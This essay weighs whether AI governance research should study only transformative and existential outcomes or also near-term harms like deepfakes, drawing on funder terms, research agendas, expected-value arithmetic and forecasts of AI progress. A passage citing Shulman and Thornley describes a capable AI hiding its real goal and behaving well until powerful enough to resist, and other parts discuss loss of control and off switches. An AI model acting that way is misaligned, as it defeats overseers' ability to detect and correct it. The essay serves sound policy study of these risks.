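# Should AI governance research focus on transformative and existential outcomes rather than near-term harms?

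## What the dispute is about and where it came from

AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. The field has far more questions than people to work on them. Suppose a research group has money to hire one person, who could study either the law on deepfakes or how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Deepfakes are realistic synthetic videos, images or recordings of a person, often released without their consent. Someone studying deepfake law would work on a harm with identifiable victims and might give a legislator a usable draft within a year. Someone studying control would work on a disaster that has not happened and may never happen, but that could leave nobody able to try again if it did.

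Some researchers think a group concerned with advanced AI should always hire people to work on controlling it, and should leave deepfakes to others unless studying them teaches something about dangers on the scale of human extinction. Others who fear the same catastrophe think the field would serve its own purpose better by working on both. Many people outside that circle think harms already under way should come first. A single hire can matter a good deal because the field is small. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview from about 2022, estimated that around 60 people were working in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects.

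### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Some definitions are stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *Realising aspirational futures*, a call for grant proposals from a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, uses the term only for a system that outperforms human experts at non-physical tasks across a wide range of fields.

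Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Rose and Bergal use the same standard in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. Transformative AI need not be artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system that remade weapons design and drug discovery but was useless at everything else might qualify.

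An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large-scale damage, whether or not it is existential, and laws define it by thresholds. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover from it. Near-term harm is harm that current AI systems already cause or soon will, such as deepfake abuse, biased decisions or fraud.

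### The narrow focus and its exception

The narrow focus is the view that research on advanced AI should study only what bears on transformative or existential outcomes. Its exception rule allows a researcher to study a near-term issue if doing so improves understanding of existential-level risk. Under this view, the group with one post would not hire someone to study deepfake law unless the applicant could show what the work would teach about that risk.

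Hardly anyone has stated the view in those words. The closest written versions are funders' eligibility terms, because funders have to turn applicants away and explain why.

The nearest equivalent in governance is the *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (Hazell, 2024) invited applications in July 2024, and the call closed on 25 January 2026. It covered six subjects, including law, company policy and international governance, and excluded governance work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks from AI. The terms contain no separate exception, but the relevance test leaves room for work that doesn't directly concern advanced AI. For example, Coefficient Giving was willing to consider historical case studies of how people managed other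 dangerous technologies, and a database of AI incidents, both of which could qualify through the lessons they offer.

The exception appears most plainly in a document about technical research, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023). It lists kinds of work that do not automatically count "unless they are carried out as part of a coherent plan" for generalising them to minimise existential risk. One is the mitigation of non-existential catastrophes, such as preventing collisions between self-driving cars or stopping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race. The institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, with a deadline in January 2026, kept the definition and added that the institute believes such work is valuable but outside the scope of the fellowship.

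Coefficient Giving's threshold is catastrophe, while the Future of Life Institute's is existential catastrophe. A project to prevent an engineered pandemic that would kill millions but not threaten humanity as a whole would easily meet Coefficient Giving's threshold. Under the institute's wording, it would need a plan connecting it to existential catastrophe.

They also differ in what would satisfy the exception. The institute asks about the researcher's plan, so a study of deepfake law by someone with no interest in existential risk would fail, however useful it turned out to be. Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* applies a much looser criterion. It includes work on today's AI done without that interest, provided it offers lessons that researchers on advanced AI "are or could be" drawing on. Almost any competent study of regulation could meet that criterion. Maas was compiling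 a bibliography, where a loose criterion does little harm, whereas a group with money for only one salary has to be stricter. The difference still matters, because a looser exception lets a narrow focus include more near-term work.

None of these documents states that others should stop working on present harms. A funder can decline to pay for something without claiming that nobody should. The claim that the whole field should adopt the narrow focus is stronger than anything in the eligibility terms, and it needs arguments that the terms do not provide.

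### Dafoe's 2018 agenda

Researchers have treated extreme outcomes as a separate category since at least Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), which set out a research agenda for what was then a new centre at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its *Winter Fellowship 2026*, the centre's successor, GovAI, credits the agenda with helping to define the field.

Dafoe opened the preface by restricting the document to extreme risks from advanced AI. He wrote that this focus did not necessarily imply that advanced AI was highly likely to produce extreme dangers, or that the most important risks were the extreme ones.

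Dafoe gave three reasons why the agenda dwells on risks more than on opportunities: risks are often more time-sensitive to anticipate, markets are often less likely to deal with them, and many people are loss averse, so preventing a loss brings them a large gain in welfare. None of these reasons favours extreme risks over moderate ones. Dafoe's only reason for focusing on extreme risks was the intended audience, "scholars, policymakers, and philanthropists who prioritize addressing extreme stakes", including many in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Dafoe therefore wrote the agenda, which may be the founding document of the narrow focus, for people who already held that focus, and did not argue for it.

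Dafoe is less restrictive elsewhere in the agenda than the preface suggests, and even in the preface he disclaims any single focus. He writes that a vast range of work needs doing and that individuals should specialise by comparative advantage, interest and insight. The agenda's four sources of catastrophic risk are AI systems that do not share human values, entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, and a slow erosion of values as competitors give up what they care about to keep pace. The agenda also has separate sections on inequality, lost jobs and public opinion.

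Dafoe observed that many near-term security problems, such as autonomous weapons, AI-enabled hacking and political influence campaigns, look like "lite" versions of transformative ones. He argued that researchers on transformative AI should know about these problems and engage with them to the extent that the problems or their solutions are similar. This is an early form of the exception rule, based on similarity.

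Dafoe explained the worry behind the boundary in a footnote. A wide definition of transformative AI lets researchers contribute to the broader conversation about AI and learn from it, but it may distract them from the most important impacts and dilute their efforts. Dafoe chose an intermediate definition, AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, which is wider than one based on comparison with the industrial revolution. This was partly because momentous things can look minor when they arrive, as the first steam engines did to most people who saw them. Two years later Dafoe published an essay arguing for a broad field.

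### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

By 2020, people commonly described the disagreement as one between researchers on "near-term" and "long-term" issues. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed how earlier writers had used the two terms and found that they bundle together several things: when an issue arises, what kind of AI it involves, how well people understand it, how much is at stake and for how many people, and how long the consequences last. The same writer sometimes defined "near-term" by date and "long-term" by the power of the technology.

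"Beyond Near- and Long-Term" divides the distinction between near-term and long-term AI research into four dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Capabilities* runs from current AI to much more advanced AI. *Impacts* runs from immediate effects on society to effects far in the future. *Certainty* is about how well established or speculative an issue is. *Extremity* is about whether a researcher prioritizes especially large-scale impacts. The first two dimensions are about time, while the last two are closer to motives for choosing a topic.

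One of Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples shows how the old vocabulary misled people. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which few experts expected such AI soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the disagreement as one about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now.

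Four issues that come up constantly in this debate look quite different when the bundled elements are considered separately. The placements below are rough, and some are debatable.

| Issue | AI involved | When it arises | How well understood | How large it could get | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake abuse | Present systems | Now | Well | Many victims, severe harm to each | Years for a victim; societies can still change course |
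| Hiring bias | Present systems | Now | Fairly well | Large groups shut out of work or pay | Possibly decades, if it becomes entrenched |
| AI-aided bioweapons | Present or somewhat stronger systems | Now or within years | Partly | Mass death, conceivably extinction | Deaths are final; humanity would probably recover |
| Loss of control | Systems more capable than people | Disputed, perhaps within years | Poorly | Everyone | Permanent |

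The size and duration of the harm, rather than its timing, separate the issues that a focus on transformative and existential outcomes includes from those it excludes. AI-aided bioweapons are a near-term problem, yet people who hold this focus study them. Hiring bias falls outside it, even though it may well still be around in thirty years. Duration distinguishes existential outcomes from merely catastrophic ones.

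Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that a central cause of the split was the tension between working on potentially extreme problems and working on well-understood ones. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and asked how anyone could work productively on that problem when nobody has set foot there. Ng's doubt is about whether research can achieve anything yet, so someone could share it while agreeing entirely about the stakes.

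Deepfake abuse ranks low in extremity and high in certainty. According to the Australian Government's *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*, much research already covers the scale of AI-made child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and ways to reduce the risk. The larger effects of deepfakes are less certain. *The deepfake blindspot in AI governance* (2025) describes a "liar's dividend", the freedom to dismiss genuine evidence by calling it fake, which weakens institutions that rely on proof. Whether these effects qualify deepfakes under the exception rule is a harder question that needs separate treatment.

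The placement of hiring bias in the table is the most open to challenge. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that algorithmic bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in far more extreme inequality than exists today. If that is right, hiring bias belongs further down the table. The dispute would then be about how likely the lock-in is, which is still a question of scale and irreversibility.

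The British government has already chosen which AI risks its own institute should focus on, and it chose them by their seriousness for security and crime rather than by how soon they might occur. When it set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and a new team was assigned to study AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are a present harm rather than an existential risk. The minister maintained that the institute's work would not change.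 Like a focus on existential outcomes, the government's approach leaves out bias, but it still includes some near-term harms.

### Why the calendar matters less than it did

In 2018 it was natural to call transformative AI a long-term matter. Dafoe cited a survey in which the median expert gave roughly a 10 per cent chance of AI better than all humans at all tasks within a decade and 25 per cent within two, though he warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on technical safety research reported that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within ten years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that systems smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s.

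The Cambridge essay recommended looking 5 to 15 years ahead, as a middle ground between today's applications and distant human-level AI. These newer forecasts place human-level AI within that same period. A researcher who starts studying how to control such AI now may therefore have less time than one who starts on deepfake law.

Short forecasts also make the narrow focus less dependent on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Someone who expects a catastrophe within fifteen years can worry about it for the sake of people already alive. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* says that nobody needs to be a longtermist to be concerned about the largest risks from AI, and that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify the concern.

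### Three positions and four points of disagreement

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute provide an example of the narrow focus. They list about 400 governance research questions meant to help avoid loss of control, catastrophic misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. They sort the questions by four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI, from an internationally agreed halt to a light-touch approach like today's. The broad portfolio is the view that people worried about existential risk should still fund and do research across many AI policy areas, because that is the better way to reduce the risk.

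Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are among those who argue for putting present harms first, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they reject AGI as the sole focus when highly capable systems already need governing.

These camps disagree about whether lessons from present harms carry over to far more capable systems, and whether the two kinds of work compete for money, people and attention or help each other. They also disagree about what moves lawmakers to act and which concerns the public trusts and will act on. Even after settling its view of how likely catastrophe is, a research group might need to take a position on these questions before it knew whom to hire.

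## The case for studying only transformative and existential outcomes

A research group that would always hire the person working on control can defend its policy by arguing that a catastrophe would destroy a great deal, that the damage would be impossible to repair, that few people are trying to prevent it, that little time may be left, or that specialising has benefits. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so someone could accept one and reject another.

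### The size of the loss

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. Killing all of them would be far worse than all the deepfake abuse that has ever occurred, so a small chance of preventing extinction could be worth more than a good chance of preventing some of that abuse. Many people who argue this way add that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and some add that it would waste what earlier generations built. The argument works without either addition, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be bad enough to justify the priority.

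The argument assumes that the chance of catastrophe is more than negligible, that governance research can reduce it, and that one extra researcher can reduce it by enough to matter. A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on the last assumption.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. In a world of 8.3 billion people, a 5 per cent chance of extinction means 415 million expected deaths, which are deaths weighted by their probability. A researcher who removed a millionth of that risk would save 415 expected lives, and one who removed a ten-billionth would save about 0.04.

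If the deepfake researcher has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 1,000 serious cases of abuse, and the group counts each case as 0.05 of a life, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.05, or 5 life-equivalents. The control researcher would match that by removing about 1.2 parts in 100 million of the extinction risk (5 ÷ 415,000,000). The 0.05 weight is a moral judgement, and others would choose differently.

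Changing the assumptions moves this break-even share a good deal.

| Assumptions | Benefit of deepfake work, in life-equivalents | Share of the extinction risk that the control researcher must remove to match it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 1.2 in 100 million |
| Extinction risk of 1 per cent | 5 | 6 in 100 million |
| Extinction risk of 0.01 per cent | 5 | 6 in a million |
| Deepfake law could prevent 100,000 cases | 500 | 1.2 in a million |

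The calculation doesn't count future generations, so someone who cares only about people alive today could still choose the control researcher. But the answer depends on the share of the risk that one researcher removes, which nobody has measured. Lowering the assumed extinction risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the break-even share fivefold, whereas the shares removed by the two control researchers in the example differ by a factor of 10,000. A law that covers a large country might well prevent 100,000 cases, as in the last row, and then even the researcher who removes a millionth of the extinction risk falls slightly short.

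If each researcher in a field of 1,000 achieved the original break-even share, together they would remove about one part in 83,000 of the risk. That seems a low threshold. If the 1,000 could remove even 1 per cent of the risk, each would achieve, on average, about 800 times the break-even share.

An average can mislead, however, because the next person the field hires may add much less than the first few did. Research can also increase the risk, for instance if it persuades a government to race, or to restrict careful developers while careless ones continue. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 49 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount has an expected effect only one-fiftieth as large as that amount. This is a real concern because people who fear extinction disagree about which intermediate goals would help. Deepfake research can backfire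 too, but a bad deepfake law can do only limited harm.

### Tiny probabilities

A researcher who removes a millionth of a 5 per cent risk of extinction lowers the chance of extinction by one in 20 million. For a researcher who removes a ten-billionth, the figure is one in 200 billion. Many people distrust any argument that justifies a decision by multiplying such a small probability by an enormous loss. If the loss can always be made bigger, any probability, however small, can dominate a decision, and people would have reason to give their wallets to a stranger who promised to save a trillion lives in return. Philosophers call the willingness to accept whatever this reasoning implies "fanaticism".

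Defenders of the narrow focus can answer part of this objection. A person's chance of making a difference may be tiny because the whole scenario is far-fetched, as with the stranger, or because many people share the work of reducing a substantial risk. A voter in a large national election has a minute chance of deciding the result, but few people think that makes voting irrational. If 10,000 researchers together cut a risk from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, nobody would call their joint effort a bet on a remote chance, even though each researcher lowers the risk by only one in a million on average.

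That answer doesn't address the lack of evidence. Pollsters can estimate how close an election will be, and historians can count past elections that turned on a few votes, but there is no record of averted extinctions from which to estimate what a governance paper achieves. If a group cannot tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-billion chance, its guess will determine its conclusion, and people who already want to work on control have a motive to guess high. It seems reasonable to ask such a group to explain specifically how its work would reach someone with the power to act on it, since a plausible chain of events is about the only check available.

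Shulman and Thornley say that the usual longtermist argument "overshoots" as a guide for governments, because it implies that if the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in existential risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would keep such a policy, so they argue that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter.

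Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the existential risk over the next century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley use these figures to derive a risk of global catastrophe of at least 17 per cent over the century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. They consider a ten-year package of American measures against all three dangers, including research on AI safety and AI governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

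A reduction of that size would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. American agencies value the lives saved by safety rules according to what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. On these cautious assumptions, the package would break even if it lowered the risk by only about 0.06 of a percentage point.

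This is good evidence that concern about catastrophe does not require unusual moral views, but weaker evidence for the narrow focus. Shulman and Thornley allot AI safety and governance at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, and they do not estimate what that part would achieve on its own. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and preventing those alone would justify the pandemic measures, but AI has no such record. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 figure by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They find that plausible, but it is a judgement about an unmeasured effect, like the share in the calculation above.

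Cost-benefit analysis also justifies every project whose benefits exceed its costs, so a government that followed it could fund both the control researcher and the deepfake researcher. A group with money for only one salary has to know which is better, and it can't learn that just by checking whether each one passes the test.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A legislature that writes a bad deepfake law can amend it when the failures become obvious. People suffer in the meantime, and some are permanently harmed, but society survives to fix the mistake. After human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. If AI systems or a dictator took permanent control, people might understand the mistake but be unable to undo it. Protections against such outcomes have to work the first time, so, on this argument, the research behind them has to come before there are any failures to study.

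*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues against waiting for AI to cause trouble before preparing for it, because nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how a system might fail. It compares waiting to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is on fire. The paper is responding to a 2019 interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expected AI systems to fail in minor ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and expected people to learn from the minor failures. Shah gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research after someone noticed that AI systems were unfair.

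Their answer establishes that society can't count on a warning, though one may still come. There is evidence in both directions on whether early failures would resemble the final one closely enough to teach people how to prevent it. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to win a video game in which a coin sat at the right-hand end of each stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model kept heading right, which showed that it hadn't learned the goal they intended. The failure was harmless, and it gave other researchers something to study. But Shulman and Thornley explain why a much more capable system might give no such sign. If it understood that people would modify it on discovering its real goal, it would have reason to behave well until AI systems were powerful enough to resist.

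The argument from irreversibility therefore depends on how likely concealment is and whether people respond to warnings by fixing the cause. Someone who expects minor failures to be frequent and informative has less reason to insist on working in advance.

People can accept that existential risk from AI is urgent and still work on present problems. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy regard the risk as pressing, but they reject the idea that researchers must choose between present and future safety, because many technical problems concern both current and future systems. Outcomes other than extinction might also be permanent. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda includes a world of high inequality, low privacy and low freedom, which could last a very long time if AI made those conditions hard to change. A group that chose its topics by whether the harm could be reversed would have to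 consider such outcomes too.

### Who else is working on it

Deepfake abuse has identifiable victims who complain to the police, talk to journalists and sue, and their stories give legislators a reason to act. Companies can also make money by selling detection tools. Extinction has no victims until it happens, and the people who would benefit from preventing it are spread across every country, so none of them has much reason to pay for the work. The first company to build advanced AI keeps most of the profit but shares the danger with everyone else. Shulman and Thornley add that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead.

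An additional person can often do more good on a problem that few people work on. Suppose, for illustration, that progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so that each doubling brings the same amount of progress. Adding one person to a field of 60 then achieves about 100 times as much as adding one to a field of 6,000.

This argument holds only if effort is equally productive on both problems. People may neglect a problem because they overlooked it or because they found nothing useful to do about it. Andrew Ng made the second point when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The first researchers on a subject without data may make less progress than the six-thousandth researcher on a subject with plenty of data.

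The comparison also needs to be between specific questions. Even if there is a large literature on deepfakes, nobody may have studied how a particular country's courts should treat them. Some questions about advanced AI, on the other hand, now get attention from wealthy companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company is pursuing automated research partly because it might help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. A group that chose by neglect alone might find a paper on deepfake evidence more valuable than another on making AI systems follow instructions. Neglect is probably a stronger reason to study questions that companies would rather not fund, such as how a government could stop those companies.

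### How fast AI is advancing

Research on control is little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant to control, whereas a good deepfake law would still help victims if it came three years late. So if transformative AI is close, a research group should hire people to work on control now and leave deepfakes until later. This argument also requires that there be enough time left for governance research to have an effect.

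Much of the evidence on pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

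If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow sixteenfold between November 2026 and March 2028, OpenAI's target date for building an automated AI researcher. The company announced in September 2026 that it had met its earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

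The trend could speed up if AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range for this estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

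Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubling the pace of AI progress would imply for Anthropic's researchers. An AI system's capability depends on computing power and the quality of its algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving them takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two count equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra then raised the figure to about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work. Cotra called the estimate very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

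Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly unsure how to interpret what they saw.

The time horizons are easier to examine. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time might also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test that without more data.

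Even people who follow the trend closely have struggled to predict it. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but also warned that METR's tasks could hardly distinguish between models at that level.

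A longer time horizon on software doesn't mean that a model can do everything a researcher does. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research.

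Work inside the companies is also messier than benchmark tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models (inference). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time in the companies' internal results with projections from METR's data. The projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

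Older forecasts point to much later dates. In the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance by 2059 of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Shulman and Thornley advise caution about such figures because small changes in the wording of a question had moved researchers' answers implausibly far in an earlier survey. The 2022 respondents answered four years before METR and OpenAI published their evidence, and they were predicting something broader than an automated AI researcher. AI could take over most AI research years before it outperformed excellent lawyers and teachers, and automating that research might be enough to make dangerous systems arrive much sooner.

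The evidence makes the arrival of very powerful AI around 2030 too plausible to ignore but far from certain. Given that uncertainty, a group can consider which hiring mistake would be worse. If it hires for control and the danger is decades away, it can still study deepfakes later, although the delay would harm people who suffer abuse in the meantime. If it hires for deepfakes and the danger arrives in 2029, it may have no chance to correct the mistake. This favours control, provided that the researcher can do something useful quickly. Someone who starts in December 2026 has fifteen months until OpenAI's target date. That might be enough time to design an emergency plan for a government, and is probably enough to draft a deepfake law, but it is too short for a doctoral thesis on the foundations of international law.

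### The advantages of a small, specialised field

The argument for doing no work on near-term harms such as deepfakes, rather than a little, is that researchers need to specialise. Work on advanced AI can require knowledge of computer chips, information security and arms-control agreements, which takes years to acquire. Researchers also need colleagues who know enough to find their mistakes. If the roughly 60 people who worked on the subject in about 2022 had split evenly among ten topics, each topic would have had six.

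Criminal lawyers, police researchers and specialists in sexual violence work on deepfakes, and they know more about abuse than most people hired to think about AGI. A firm limit on a group's scope helps it leave the subject to them. Without one, staff may drift towards topics with better data, quicker publication and more grateful policymakers, and each step away from the original purpose can look sensible on its own. Dafoe worried about this kind of dilution in 2018.

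But comparative advantage depends on the person. An expert on the law of intimate images might be excellent on deepfakes and useless on the security of AI models. A strict group would reply that it shouldn't employ that expert, but it can only choose among the people who apply. A weak researcher on control may remove none of the risk or even add to it, and so fall short of even the small break-even share in the calculation.

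The argument for specialisation also weakens somewhat as a field grows. A field of sixty people can hardly spare anyone, but a field of several thousand could assign ten people to deepfakes with almost no effect on its other work. And if everyone in a field studies the same few scenarios, they could all be badly wrong without finding out.

### A narrow agenda in practice

A group that excludes ordinary harms still has much to study, as the 2025 agenda by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows. The institute, founded in 2000, did mostly technical research until it turned towards policy and communications in 2023. Barnett and Scher think current AI development has an unacceptably high chance of ending in human extinction.

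Their four core risks are loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI soon. Misuse includes catastrophes that people cause through carelessness as well as deliberate ones.

Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond and rate how much of each risk would remain. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them. In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build superhuman AI and tries to control its development worldwide. *Light-Touch* leaves companies largely in charge, as they are now. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, rival powers hold each other back by threatening to damage any AI project that gets too far ahead.

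| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they explain the agenda's priorities. The agenda focuses mostly on the off switch. Barnett and Scher do not think governments are ready to halt AI development, so they mainly ask that humanity preserve the option. The necessary research covers how to handle an immediate emergency, such as an AI system acting out of control, as well as a short pause and a moratorium that could last decades. A researcher might ask how governments could monitor the computing power they know about, whether controls on specialised chips could sustain a long halt, or what else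 could restrain developers if they need fewer chips.

This choice follows from the argument about irreversibility. If nobody knows whether the next system will be safe, being able to stop is valuable even to someone who doubts that stopping will be necessary. Barnett and Scher argue that the same capacity would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous technology, so people who disagree with them about loss of control could still support it. They acknowledge that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, and they give even their favoured scenario only a medium rating for lock-in.

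The agenda contains about 400 questions, more than six for each person in a field of 60, which also supports the argument from specialisation. Barnett and Scher mark some questions as especially important, but these and their sub-questions still account for about 40 per cent of the projects. Many of the questions are one or two steps away from being projects that someone could start. Even with this narrow focus, a group that adopted the agenda would still have to decide whom to hire.

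None of the agenda's four core risks or section headings concerns deepfakes, biased decisions, fraud or lost jobs. A focus on large-scale outcomes can include some of these. The Global Priorities Institute also starts from the largest risks, but it asks whether AI will cause mass unemployment and entrench inequality. Barnett and Scher say little about how AI development should resume after a halt. They also refer readers to other work for the full argument that loss of control is likely, although their ranking depends heavily on it. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent could accept that all four risks are real and still think that more of the 400 questions should be about preventing war or dictatorship than about the off switch.

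## Why some who fear existential risk want broader research

Someone can agree that extinction would be far worse than any amount of deepfake abuse and still think it unwise to hire only people who work on controlling AI. Nobody knows what sequence of events would lead to an AI catastrophe, or what kind of expert a government would want advising it if one threatened. Supporters of broader research think that a field that studies only a few scenarios may prepare for the wrong ones.

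### Three pictures of advanced AI

Dafoe wrote the 2018 agenda for people who already cared most about extreme risks. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), he urged much the same audience to broaden its work. His argument starts from three ways of picturing advanced AI.

In the superintelligence scenario, one or a few AI agents become far more capable than people. If their aims differ from human ones, they could take control or cause extinction. The danger grows if the systems improve themselves quickly, and if rival developers have reason to cut corners to win. A developer who succeeded would still have to decide who controls the system and who shares the wealth it creates.

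In the ecology picture, many different AI systems interact, some acting like agents and others more like services or companies. Together they could surpass people at strategically important tasks even if no single system were superintelligent. Dafoe cites Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace people economically without a single moment when a superintelligence takes over.

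In the third picture, AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Even fairly ordinary AI could reduce the share of income that goes to workers, make surveillance cheap, concentrate markets and shift military power. Dafoe thought most economists and policy analysts held something close to this view.

Someone who mainly fears superintelligence might still study AI as a general purpose technology to anticipate the politics of the world in which superintelligence arrives.

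The last two pictures make it easier to see what Dafoe calls structural risk, which people often miss. Most analysts look for misuse, where somebody uses AI unethically, or for accidents, where a system causes harm that its developers could in principle have foreseen. In both cases, somebody could have prevented the harm shortly before it happened. Dafoe adds structural risk to cover cases where a technology changes people's circumstances so that harm follows without any one person being clearly at fault. For example, the combustion engine led to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, and even a careful driver in a well-built car contributes to climate change. Similarly, two nuclear powers might each use AI to improve their undersea sensors for defensive reasons. Each could then fear that the other could find its submarines, and in a crisis both would be more tempted to strike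 first.

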